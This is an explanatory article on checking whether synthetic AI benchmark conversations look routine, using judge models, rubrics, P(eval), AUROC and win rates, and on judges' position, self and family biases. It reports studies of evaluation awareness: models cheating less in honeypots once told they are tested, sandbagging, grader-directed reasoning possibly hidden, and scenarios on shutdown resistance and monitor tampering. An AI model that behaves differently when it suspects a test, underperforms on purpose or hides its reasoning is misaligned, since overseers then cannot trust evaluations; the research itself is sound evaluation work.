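# Using panels of judge models to check that AI benchmark conversations look routine

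## What does it mean for a test conversation to look routine, and why does it matter?

A benchmark for AI assistants is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare models. Benchmarks that measure behaviour, such as honesty or care with a user's money, often consist of conversations. Many of these are synthetic, meaning that a language model wrote all or part of them. Researchers who publish such a benchmark need evidence that its conversations look like ordinary use of an assistant rather than a test. They usually cite a realism score, which is a language model's numerical rating of how closely a conversation resembles real use. They often average the scores from several developers' models so that no single model's bias determines the result.

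Suppose a joiner pastes a kitchen quote into an assistant: units £2,400, labour £1,850, tiles £310, total £4,260. He types above it, "can you make this sound a bit friendlier, its going to the customer tonight". The assistant returns a warmer version, and he answers, "perfect, now a short one for text". Nothing in the exchange mentions a test, but the items add up to £4,560, and the benchmark records whether the assistant points out the missing £300.

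The generator is the model that wrote the joiner's messages. In a live version it would play him, replying to whatever the assistant produced. The target model is the assistant, whose behaviour the benchmark measures. The judge model reads the dialogue and scores or classifies it, in this case for realism. (A benchmark may also use a judge to decide whether the target model caught the mistake, which is a separate job.)

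### Three properties that share the name "realism"

When a paper calls a conversation "realistic", the word may mean that the situation could happen, that a person would write that way, or that nobody could tell the whole conversation from real use. A conversation can easily meet one of these standards without meeting all three.

The joiner's situation could certainly happen, but the conversation would not look routine if the generator had kept the same job and wrong total and opened with "I am a self-employed joiner preparing a quotation for a residential client. Please revise the text below to adopt a friendlier tone while keeping all details accurate." Few people introduce themselves to an assistant for a two-minute errand, and the remark about accuracy draws attention to the wrong total. The generator could just as easily have described an impossible job in natural wording, by keeping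 the hurried "its going to the customer tonight" but putting 400 square metres of tiling into a one-bedroom flat.

Finding out whether test conversations can be told apart from real use requires comparing a set of them with real conversations. Suppose a benchmark has 500 dialogues like the joiner's, all plausible and well worded, each with a pasted document, exactly one mistake in it, and a request about something other than the mistake. Anyone who sees only one of them will take it for ordinary use. Anyone who sees fifty of them beside fifty real conversations will probably tell the two groups apart quickly, because real users also paste documents with no mistakes, or with six. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, warn that hand-written and synthetic prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests. Narrowness is a fault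 of the whole collection, so it can't be fixed by improving a single dialogue.

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* applies the comparative standard. The researchers had models continue conversations from real use and counted how often the models took the conversation to be an evaluation. The rate was similar to the rate in live traffic, while the rate in traditional evaluations was not. The rate in real use is the right baseline, rather than zero, because real conversations can look like tests too. For example, a teacher might paste in an exam question that looks exactly like a benchmark item.

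A test conversation looks routine if a reader who sees only that conversation finds the situation plausible, the wording natural and no sign of a test. This is a weaker standard than being indistinguishable from real use, because the conversation could still stand out when compared with thousands of real logs. The standard also depends on the reader. The most important reader is the target model, which may notice cues that a person would miss.

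### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not its output mentions this. Researchers look for it in the reasoning that many models write before they answer, or they show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test.

The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early measurement, from 2025, of how well models can tell tests from real use. Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, half from tests and half from real use, covering both plain chat and agent work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, the best of nine models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on the agent transcripts. On the chat transcripts, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, while human readers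 scored 0.81. The giveaways included formatting and synthetic web pages, and the strongest models sometimes named the benchmark. All the models also answered "test" too often, and a similar model serving as judge may have the same bias.

Newer models have replaced all of those, and later evidence points to more awareness. OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, looked back at a stretch of training for o3, an earlier reasoning model, that aimed only at capability and included no tasks on alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model's reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over that stretch. More recently, the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness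 than GPT-6 Astra.

Counts like these can miss a lot. In one scenario, which tempts the model to falsify a log, Schoen and Nitishinskaya saw reasoning about graders and oversight fall from 54.9% of samples late in that training to 2.7% in the released model. They could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning that way or had only stopped writing it down. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic concedes in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than its researchers believe.

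A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and there is some recent evidence for this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, an environment that offers an obvious chance to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line at the top of the prompt stated that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also almost never cheated in most of peralice's other honeypots, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have exploitable flaws. The honeypots alone would therefore have made the model look much more honest than it was. The work took a couple of days and the added line was tried in only one environment, and peralice calls the results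 very tentative.

In tests of dangerous capabilities, a model might instead deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. A reassuringly low score would then be poor evidence of what the model can do.

### When the test makes models look worse

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found an error in the opposite direction. They studied how agents respond when they meet a warning, restriction or other obstacle during a long task. They measured the difference between a model's performance on the evaluation and its performance on decisions in production (real use) that test a comparable distinction. According to the news site Infobae, which gives the detailed figures, they compared a safety test about respecting warnings with similar situations from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

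All six models had lower success rates in the test than in comparable Codex use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their written reasoning also mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use.

It would be natural to conclude that recognising the test caused the poor behaviour, but Hsu and Arnesen's intervention counts against that simple account. When they merely told the agent that it was in an evaluation, performance did not change significantly. When they told it what the evaluation was for, performance moved a lot: a correct statement of the objective shifted success substantially one way and an incorrect statement shifted it the other. (The models already mentioned an evaluation in more than half of the test cases, so the bare announcement may have had little left to change.)

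The runs without any such hint are consistent with this. When a model correctly reasoned that the objective was to respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it reasoned that the objective was the opposite, to resist prompt injection, it succeeded 22.8% of the time. The overall rate was 46.1%. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. A model expecting this attack probably mistakes a genuine warning in a file for a planted instruction and ignores it, which would be correct if the test were about prompt injection. The models that most often named a wrong objective in their reasoning also had the largest gaps.

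Schoen and Nitishinskaya described the same possibility some months earlier. They use "metagaming" for any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story, and they note that this reasoning can be wrong. For example, a model can identify an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obeying every instruction.

Infobae reports the study's own caveats that the test cases only approximately match real ones and that a sample of six models limits the conclusions. The approximate matching is the more serious problem, because if the test cases were harder than their Codex counterparts, success would be lower even if awareness played no part. The intervention partly addresses this by showing that a belief about the objective can change the score, but it doesn't show that such beliefs account for the whole gap. The 61.3% and 22.8% figures are even weaker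 evidence, since the correct guesses may have come from the runs with the clearest warnings.

This finding and the peralice result can both be right, although they seem to conflict. One added line in peralice changed Fable 5.2's behaviour a great deal, but that line both announced an evaluation and stated that the benchmark measured behaviour, which comes close to giving away the objective. The models and tasks also differ.

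A clue that a conversation is a test distorts the result largely through the objective it suggests. In the stiff version of the joiner's request, "keeping all details accurate" suggests a test of accuracy, and a target model that notices this will check the sum and pass more often than it would with a real joiner. If the sentence had said "change only the tone" just as stiffly, it might have suggested a test of following instructions literally, and the model would have left the wrong total alone. In either case, the researchers wouldn't learn how the assistant treats real joiners.

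### What real traffic can and cannot replace

In a December 2026 post on measuring alignment, OpenAI drew on the Hsu and Arnesen study to argue that evaluation awareness can make tests overestimate misbehaviour as well as underestimate it. The post also reports that models that scored better on the test tended to do better in production, so the test still helped to rank models even though its estimate of how often they respect warnings was wrong. A benchmark whose conversations look somewhat artificial may therefore be useful for comparing models but not for estimating their real behaviour.

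OpenAI monitors real use as one of three approaches that the post describes. The others are fixed evaluations for known failures and auditor agents, which are AI systems that vary tasks and environments to find misbehaviour. Monitoring real use makes models harder to compare, because users and tasks change over time. Some failures are also too rare to turn up in routine traffic or too serious to wait for, and monitors may miss others. Fixed evaluations avoid some of these problems, but they look like tests.

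Replaying real conversations partly solves this problem. In its summary of the deployment-simulation work, OpenAI lists recognisability as a common weakness of traditional evaluations, but says many of its own avoid it because they draw on production traffic. According to the December post, however, even a replay of a real task has to simulate the responses of the agent's tools, and inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the environment is artificial. More capable models are better at spotting these inconsistencies. An environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify, so a realism check eventually goes out of date.

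### Why researchers turn to judge models

The obvious way to check whether conversations look routine is to have people read them, but this is slow. At three minutes per dialogue, one reader needs fifty hours to read a benchmark of a thousand. Researchers also need a second reader to learn whether the first was idiosyncratic, which adds another fifty hours. They have to repeat the work whenever they rewrite the dialogues to make them more realistic or want to compare two generators.

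In Needham and colleagues' experiment, nine models judged each of 1,000 transcripts under five wordings of the question, for a total of 45,000 readings, while only two people supplied the human comparison. Reading for subtle signs is also slower than ordinary reading. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to notice that words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" in a model's reasoning had come to refer to graders.

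So cost is the main reason for using a judge model, and accuracy is a weaker one. On plain chat, the kind of conversation the joiner has, the human readers in the 2025 experiment still beat every model. A judge model's one possible advantage over them is that it may respond to the same cues as the target model, and its score is useful to the extent that it does.

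## How does a judge model turn a conversation into a realism score?

A judge model produces text, so researchers must decide what it will read, what to ask it, and how to turn its answers into a realism score. Recent papers use four main formats. The judge can rate a conversation on a scale, classify it as a test or real use, pick the more realistic of two conversations, or compare two with the option of declining to choose. The same judge can give the same conversations a good score in one format and a poor score in another.

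### Rating on a rubric

The judge model is given a rubric, which lists criteria and describes what each mark means. It reads one conversation at a time and marks it on each criterion, and the researchers average the marks.

In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) used a rubric to check a benchmark of 400 scenarios about scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues its own goals. They had Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, judge 200 randomly chosen scenarios. For each one, the model read a structured description of the organisation and the agent's role, short-term task, long-term goal and tools. They instructed it in the prompt to consider only whether the scenario was feasible and plausible, not whether it was ethical or safe.

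The judge then used a scale from 1 to 4 to answer twelve questions, such as whether someone in that role would realistically have that much access. A 1 meant experts would immediately reject the scenario as making no sense, and a 4 meant an expert would say "I've seen basically this exact situation before". Three more questions, scored 0 or 1, covered internal consistency.

The average mark was 3.21 out of 4, and the consistency questions averaged 0.97 out of 1. (In the prompt as published, the question about contradictions gives both 1 and 0 as the mark for "no", so it is unclear what that part of the 0.97 means.)

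Ruan and colleagues also had people rate 40 scenarios with the same rubric, and they describe the results as consistent with the judge's. The overall averages agree, since the human ratings work out to about 3.3, but the scores for individual parts of the scenarios agree much less. The judge rated the short-term tasks highest (3.43) and the long-term goals (3.10) and environments (3.11) lowest. People rated the environments (3.81) and long-term goals (3.41) highest. Their lowest score on any question, 2.70, was for whether the agent could solve the task with the tools it had.

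The human sample was small, so chance may explain some of the disagreement. Still, a researcher would have rewritten the long-term goals first if they relied on the judge, but started with the tasks and tools if they relied on the human ratings.

The judge also read descriptions and no dialogue, so the 3.21 is evidence that the situations are plausible but not that the wording is natural. (Qwen3-32B had also generated some of the scenarios, which raises the problem of self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output.)

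A rubric can also cover wording. In *DeEscalWild*, Hasan, Charu and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of 1,500 real encounters between police and civilians and used them to train small models to play the civilian in exercises for officers. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, scored the models' replies from 0 to 100 for plausible behaviour, natural language and faithfulness to the character. In one example, an officer orders a driver out of a car. Before training, one model answered, "I am afraid I cannot comply with that request." After training, it answered, "I ain't getting out!" That model's realism score rose from 35.4 to 62.1 with Gemini as judge, and from 34.8 to 60.8 with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's scores were 0.4 to 1.5 points lower throughout.

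Two specialists in de-escalation and crisis work also rated replies from five of the models in twelve scenarios. Their ratings correlated strongly with the judges' scores, at 0.81, where 1 is perfect. This supports using the scores to rank the models, but it doesn't show how realistic a reply with a score of 62 is, because the main results include no score for what the real civilians said. A real driver's reply might have scored 95 or 65.

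### Classifying a conversation as a test or real use

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, built real conversations into the measurement. They assembled 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, covering both chat and agent work. The judge reads one transcript, followed by a probe question such as whether the interaction is more likely to come from a benchmark or from a live service. It answers with one of two labels, "test" or "real use". The researchers repeat this with several questions and calculate the probability of evaluation, P(eval):

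P(eval) = number of "test" answers ÷ number of questions asked

If the judge answered "test" to two of five questions about the joiner's conversation, its P(eval) would be 0.4.

The wording of the question strongly affects the score. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind transcripts from two benchmarks built on realistic work, it almost never answered "test" (0.00 to 0.05). When they asked about the origin of the same transcripts, it nearly always did (above 0.89). Both answers are reasonable, because someone can put a practical task into a benchmark. A realism score from a single question may therefore depend mostly on whether the question is about motivation or origin.

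The best questions also differ from judge to judge. Li and colleagues wrote or collected 20 questions. Seventeen are directly about testing, and three are about indirect signs of it, such as whether the user already seems to know what a good answer would be. For each judge, they tried all 21,699 combinations of up to five questions on a fifth of the transcripts and kept the one that best separated tests from real use.

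P(eval) also needs a baseline from real use. In one experiment, six models judged real coding conversations with different AI assistants. The average P(eval) was 0.41 when the assistant was Claude Opus, 0.53 for a GPT model and 0.60 for a Gemini model. A synthetic benchmark with a P(eval) of 0.5 would look no more artificial than these real conversations on average.

The choice of target model, which plays the assistant, accounted for 11.25% of the variation in P(eval), mainly because of the model's writing style rather than the tasks users brought to it. Switching to another target model can therefore change a benchmark's realism score, even if the user's messages stay the same.

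Li and colleagues compare the two groups of transcripts using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript has a higher P(eval) than a randomly chosen real one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two test transcripts score 0.8 and 0.4, and two real ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The test transcript scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, all except 0.4 with 0.6, so the AUROC is 0.75. The full set of 413 and 333 transcripts gives 137,529 pairs.

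Needham and colleagues scored their nine models on this scale, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for perfect performance. A high score is a success when measuring a model's ability to recognise tests, but a benchmark author who wants routine-looking conversations hopes for a score near 0.5.

Across twelve judges, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best, which suggests that an older judge may miss what a current target model would detect. Many of the test transcripts were short questions and answers from well-known benchmarks, so the AUROC figures don't show how easily judges would recognise carefully written dialogues.

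Li and colleagues prefer AUROC to the raw P(eval) because asking about evaluation may itself make a judge suspicious. If the question raises every transcript's score by about the same amount, the ranking stays the same and so does the AUROC. They point out that AUROC only partly corrects for this effect. For example, the question might raise suspicion mostly about ambiguous real conversations, which would change the ranking.

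Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice on its own, since a model that can't separate tests from real use when asked directly is unlikely to do so unasked. An AUROC near 0.5 from a strong judge would therefore be good evidence that a benchmark looks like real use, unless the judge was deliberately giving wrong answers. Li and colleagues did not test for that possibility.

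### Comparing a synthetic conversation with a real one

AUROC compares pairs of conversations, but the judge never sees a pair. It scores each transcript separately, and the researchers do the pairing afterwards. In a paired comparison, the judge reads a synthetic conversation and a real one together and ranks them by realism. If there are n synthetic conversations and m real ones, and the judge compares every possible pair once, the realism win rate is

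W = (1 ÷ nm) × Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is 1 if the judge ranks synthetic conversation i as more realistic than real conversation j, and 0 if it doesn't. In words, W is the number of comparisons that the synthetic side wins, divided by the number of comparisons.

Menon, who studied this measure in 2026 through an AI safety mentoring programme, gives the prompt that Kissane and colleagues used in their work on making test conversations more realistic. They told the judge that one of two transcripts came from a synthetic evaluation and the other from a real user, and asked it to rank them from least to most realistic.

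The target win rate is 50% because a judge that can find no difference between the two conversations can't base its choice on which one is synthetic. Over many comparisons, with each side appearing first equally often, the synthetic conversation will then win about half. A rate well below 50% means the judge can often pick out the synthetic conversation. If the rate is well above 50%, the judge can also tell the two groups apart, but it has them the wrong way round. A judge at 80% would identify the synthetic conversations as well as a judge at 20% if it reversed its answers.

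However, a win rate of 50% doesn't prove that the judge found no difference. A judge that always chose the second transcript would produce a win rate of exactly 50% if the benchmark dialogue came second in half the comparisons. A benchmark would also score 50% if half its dialogues beat every real conversation and the other half lost to every one. The losing dialogues would be obvious tests, and you would need a win rate for each dialogue to find them.

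The choice of real conversations can also affect the score. If the joiner's quote appears next to a request for a poem, the judge may respond to the difference in subject. Menon therefore used a model to pick real conversations that resembled the synthetic ones in topic and complexity.

The win rate and AUROC are closely related. If a judge always ranked two conversations in the same order as the scores it gave them separately, the win rate would be 1 minus the AUROC, so an AUROC of 0.89 would correspond to a win rate of 11%. However, judges sometimes rank a pair differently from their separate scores.

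### Letting the judge decline to choose

A paired comparison with only two answers forces the judge to pick one even when it can't tell the conversations apart. *TRACER* (Kher, DK et al., 2026) allowed a third answer. The paper presents a method that helps agents choose the right software tool, and tests it on generated customer-service dialogues about shop orders and phone accounts. The judge read one of these dialogues next to a conversation from an existing benchmark, τ²-bench. It was told that a human had written one and a model the other, and was asked which was the model's. If both read equally naturally, the judge was to answer "cannot_tell".

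The prompt also told the judge what to ignore:

- the topic, and whether the two conversations matched in topic or structure
- the number of requests and whether they had anything to do with each other
- the length of the conversation and the number of turns
- the labels that hid the names of the tools
- any memory of particular datasets
- messiness or clean writing as such

It was to judge only the language, including word choice, tone, rhythm, hedging, self-correction and small talk.

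These instructions remove some unfair clues, but they also limit what the result can show. The 500 dialogues with exactly one mistake each could all pass this comparison if their wording is natural, because the prompt tells the judge to ignore the pattern they share. The target model won't get that instruction, so it could still recognize the test from the pattern.

The judge picked the generated dialogue as the human one in 57.0% of retail pairs and 68.9% of telecom pairs. Three human reviewers did the same in 40 (67.8%) of the 59 pairs they felt able to decide. The retail conversations used for comparison came from public τ²-bench leaderboard runs in which models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.5 had played the assistant, so the prompt's claim that a human had written one of the two dialogues was false. Kher and colleagues note that the τ²-bench side often reads as generated. The result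 is reasonable evidence that their dialogues sound more natural than those of another benchmark, but not that they resemble real use.

Letting the judge decline is useful because it separates guesses from firm choices that happen to cancel out, but researchers must then decide how to count the undecided pairs. Suppose that in 100 comparisons the judge picks the synthetic dialogue as human 40 times, picks the other one 20 times and declines 40 times. The synthetic side's share is 67% if the researchers drop the undecided pairs, 60% if they count each as half a win, and 40% if they count them as non-wins. Kher and colleagues dropped the human reviewers' undecided pairs but don't report how often the judge declined, so the judge's 57.0% and the reviewers' 67.8% may not be comparable.

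### One set of dialogues, two verdicts

A rubric and a paired comparison can disagree. Suppose a small benchmark has four dialogues like the joiner's. A judge first rates each dialogue alone for plausibility, from 1 to 4, then compares it with four real conversations, once in each order, which makes eight comparisons per dialogue.

| Synthetic dialogue | Rating alone | Wins in 8 comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
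| Joiner's quote | 4 | 2 |
| Caterer's menu | 4 | 2 |
| Tutor's timetable | 3 | 1 |
| Landlord's letter | 4 | 3 |
| Whole set | 3.75 on average | 8 of 32 (25%) |

Readers would think the dialogues were very realistic if a paper reported only the 3.75 out of 4, but would learn that the judge could usually spot them if it reported only the 25%.

Even if the judge also rates the real conversations, the synthetic dialogues can look more plausible than the real ones. Suppose the real conversations get 3, 4, 2 and 3, because one user pasted half a document and another never made it clear what he wanted. Their average is 3.0, which is below the synthetic average. If the judge had preferred the higher-rated conversation in each pair, with ties counting as half a win, the synthetic dialogues would have won 78% of the time instead of 25%.

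Both numbers are valid because they measure different things. With the rubric, the judge rates whether the situation makes sense, and a generator that follows instructions will write situations that do. In the paired comparison, the judge chooses which conversation came from a real user, and a tidy dialogue looks staged next to a real one that includes a half-pasted document.

### How fragile is the win rate?

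In the invented example, the two formats give different results because the judge answers a different question in each. Menon found that results can differ even when the questions are nearly the same. The study used ten synthetic transcripts and ten real ones. The synthetic transcripts were made with Petri, an auditing tool in which one model simulates the user and the environment to test another model. Five tested whether a coding agent would resist a shutdown, and five tested whether it would tamper with the system monitoring it. The real transcripts were technical conversations from WildChat-1M, a public collection of chats with an AI assistant. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both since superseded.

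Menon first had the judges compare every synthetic transcript with every real one, in both orders and three times over, for a total of 300 comparisons per scenario type. Both judges favoured whichever transcript appeared second. With Sonnet 4.5, the synthetic transcripts' win rate was 30 to 43 percentage points higher when they appeared second than when they appeared first. With Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that one transcript "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it appeared first, but called it "a genuine research implementation" when it appeared second.

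Menon then had the judges rate each transcript on its own, from 0 (definitely synthetic) to 10 (definitely real). No synthetic transcript had a higher average rating than any real one, which predicts a win rate of 0%. But in the paired comparisons, even after Menon balanced the order, the win rates were 28% to 45% with Sonnet 4.5 and 4.4% to 7% with Opus 4.5. A benchmark author who reported 45% would make the conversations seem almost indistinguishable from real use, although the same judge rated none of them above a real one when it read them separately.

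Showing every pair in both orders, as Menon recommends, only partly solves the problem. A judge might pick the second transcript automatically in 40% of comparisons and correctly identify the real one in all the others. The synthetic transcript would then win 40% of the time when it came second and never when it came first, for a balanced win rate of 20%. That rate suggests the judge had some real difficulty telling the transcripts apart, even though it was right every time it based its choice on the content. Balancing turns the preference for one position into random error, which moves a low win rate towards 50%, the result a benchmark author hopes for.

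On this rough model, Sonnet 4.5's preference for the second transcript would explain a balanced win rate of about 15% to 22%, around half of what Menon observed. Opus 4.5's preference would explain well over half. The rest must have some other cause, and Menon notes that the judges became less certain when a second transcript was present. Publishing the win rate for each order as well as the average shows readers how large the position effect was.

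The judges were more accurate when they saw one transcript at a time than when they compared it with a real one. The single-transcript format is also closer to the target model's situation, since the target sees one conversation at a time with no real example beside it. But nobody asks the target to rate the conversation for realism, and Menon leaves open which format better reflects the kind of evaluation awareness that matters. Menon recommends using the win rate as one of several measures, which also include separate ratings and counts of how often the target model mentions a test in its reasoning.

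The study used only two judges, both from Anthropic, so judges from other model families may have weaker position effects or the opposite preference. It covered two types of scenario and used a single pair of models to generate the transcripts. It had only ten real conversations, although Menon tried other selections and found little difference. The real conversations were shorter than the synthetic ones and came from a chat service, while the synthetic ones showed an agent using tools. These differences may have made the separate ratings unusually easy, and a better-matched set might not have produced a prediction of exactly 0%.

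The difference between the two judges is harder to attribute to the materials, because both read the same transcripts. Using only Sonnet 4.5 as the judge would have produced a win rate several times higher than using only Opus 4.5.

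## What goes wrong when one model does all the judging?

The gap between Menon's two judges could have more than one cause. The judges may differ in strictness, the tendency to score everything low or high, whoever wrote it. A judge may also show self-preference, scoring its own output higher than equally good output from other models. If it also favors other models from its own developer, as when one GPT model judges another, this is family preference. A single judge's score doesn't show whether any of these affected it.

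### Strictness

A strict judge does little harm when a researcher only compares scores from that judge. If it takes two points off every dialogue, a rewritten benchmark still beats the old version by the same margin. Strictness becomes a problem when the researcher reports a score by itself or compares it with another judge's score. In the police-dialogue study by Hasan and colleagues, the two judges' scores were close enough that this didn't matter much.

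The choice of judge also matters when scoring models that play the user. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) started from 795 real conversations and had a model describe each user's goal, tone and persona. Six models then played those users in conversation with an assistant, and judges scored how human the user's side sounded. Changing the judge changed the scores and, in some cases, the order of closely matched models.

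Strictness can explain the shift in scores but not the change in order, because subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the order. Either some judges reacted differently to particular models' writing, or the closest scores were too noisy to rank.

Hathidara and colleagues also run controls that compare human with human and model with model, which help interpret a judge's strictness. The police study's main results lacked the kind of baseline that the human controls provide.

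### Telling preference from quality

A judge that gives its own dialogues the highest score may be scoring them correctly. Suppose four models each write a set of dialogues like the joiner's. People rate the realism of each set from 0 to 10, and then one judge does the same.

| Who wrote the dialogues | People's score | Judge's score | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The judge itself | 8 | 8.0 | 0 |
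| Another model in its family | 7 | 6.5 | −0.5 |
| Unrelated model B | 7 | 6.0 | −1 |
| Unrelated model C | 5 | 4.0 | −1 |

Measuring a judge's bias toward its own dialogues requires comparing its scores with people's, both on those dialogues and on dialogues from unrelated models. Here, the judge gives its own dialogues an 8 and the others an average of 5, while people give them 8 and 6. The judge's gap is 3 points and people's is 2, so preference accounts for 1 point. The judge's scores alone would suggest a bias of 3 points. Comparing the judge with people only on its own dialogues would suggest no bias, because both give an 8, but the judge would have given a 7 if it had scored its own dialogues as strictly as the others.

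Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use a regression that makes both comparisons at once. Leaving out a constant and an adjustment for each scoring criterion, it is

score = δ + β × quality + γ × own + λ × family + error

Here "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the text and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if another model in the judge's family wrote it. δ is the judge's strictness, and β measures how strongly its scores follow human-measured quality. γ is self-preference and λ is family preference.

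In the table, the scores for the two unrelated models give a δ of −1 and a β of 1. The formula then predicts a 7 for the judge's own dialogues, and the actual score is 8, so γ is 1. It predicts a 6 for the other family member, and the actual score is 6.5, so λ is 0.5.

The β term matters because some judges spread their scores less than people do. If the judge had given model C a 5 instead of a 4, β would be 0.5, the predicted score for its own dialogues would be 6.5, and its self-preference would be 1.5 points.

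Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied this to question answering and summarisation. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then judged all the answers, while three trained people rated every answer on six criteria such as completeness. The judging took place in November 2024, and newer models have since replaced all nine, so the results don't describe current models. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than the human ratings justified. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

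These effects were small, but so were the differences between the models. Nearly all the average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and a gap of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be about the size of the bias.

The method depends on an accurate measure of quality. The human raters' agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. All three gave the same score 81% of the time, but mostly because high scores were so common. Noise in the human ratings makes β too small, so the other terms pick up some of the real differences in quality. A strong model will then seem to favour itself and a weak one to mark itself down, which fits the results for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B rather well.

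Two findings suggest that this explanation is incomplete. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured itself even though it was a weaker model. The results also stayed similar when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human ratings with scores from judges in a model family they had left out of the comparison.

### Self-preference in newer judges

Human raters aren't necessary when a program can check the answer. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a particular test. They took only the criteria that an output failed and counted how often each of twelve judges wrongly passed them. They divided each judge's error rate on its own output by its average error rate on output from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

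On a programming benchmark, GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 (38%) of the 337 tests that its own code had failed. Its average for unrelated models' code was 1.9%, so the rate for its own code was 20 times as high. The same ratio was 1.8 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.83 for Qwen 3 235B, which wrongly passed its own code slightly less often than unrelated models' code.

GPT-5 rarely fails these tests, so its mistakes may be unusually hard to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and another strong model had failed. The ratio was still about 5 when the other model was Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 12 when it was Qwen 3 235B. The difficulty of the mistakes probably explains part of the original figure, but not all of it.

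A model that misinterprets a problem when it writes code can easily make the same mistake when it judges that code. Its scores then favour its own work even if it has no bias toward its own style, so "preference" may be a misleading word for this.

Pombal and colleagues also used a medical chat benchmark with more subjective criteria, taking the majority vote of five judges as the correct answer. After they adjusted for GPT-5's general strictness, it scored itself 4.6 points too high on a 100-point scale. Llama 4 Maverick showed the opposite bias, with a ratio of 0.71.

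The most recent evidence comes from *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026). Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with authorship hidden. To measure a model's bias toward its own answers, the researchers took the average place the other seven models gave an answer and subtracted the place given by the model that wrote it. If the others ranked an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it third, the bias is 2 places.

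All eight judges favoured themselves, by an average of 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the scoring criteria from the prompt made little difference. Showing the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias by 0.09 places, so hiding the names is not much of a safeguard.

A strict judge can favor its own answers while giving them low scores, so strictness and self-preference need to be measured separately. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5. But it ranked those answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, and placed them above 93.7% of their competitors.

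Ansari and colleagues have not finished their physician review, so they can't say whose rankings are closest to clinical opinion. A judge that disagrees with the other seven about its own answer could be right. But all eight can't be right about their own answers, because the correct places would average 4.5, and the reported bias implies that the places the judges gave themselves average about 3.4.

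### Preference for relatives

Picking a judge that wrote none of the dialogues doesn't prevent bias if the judge favours models from its own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested for this with judges that never saw their own output. They used four model families from 2024, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A larger model from each family compared pairs of the four families' answers to 194 prompts. Every judge saw every pair in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments.

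The Yi and Qwen judges favored their own families equally, each giving its family's answers 7.6 points more support than the other three judges did, but this wasn't visible from either judge's scores alone. The Yi judge looked fair because it gave Yi's answers 49.7% of the available support, counting a tie as half a win, and the other families' answers 50.1% on average. But Yi's answers were the weakest of the four, and the other judges gave them only 42.1%. The Qwen judge looked very biased because it gave Qwen's answers 62.0% and everyone else's 46.0%, but the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly, giving them 54.4%.

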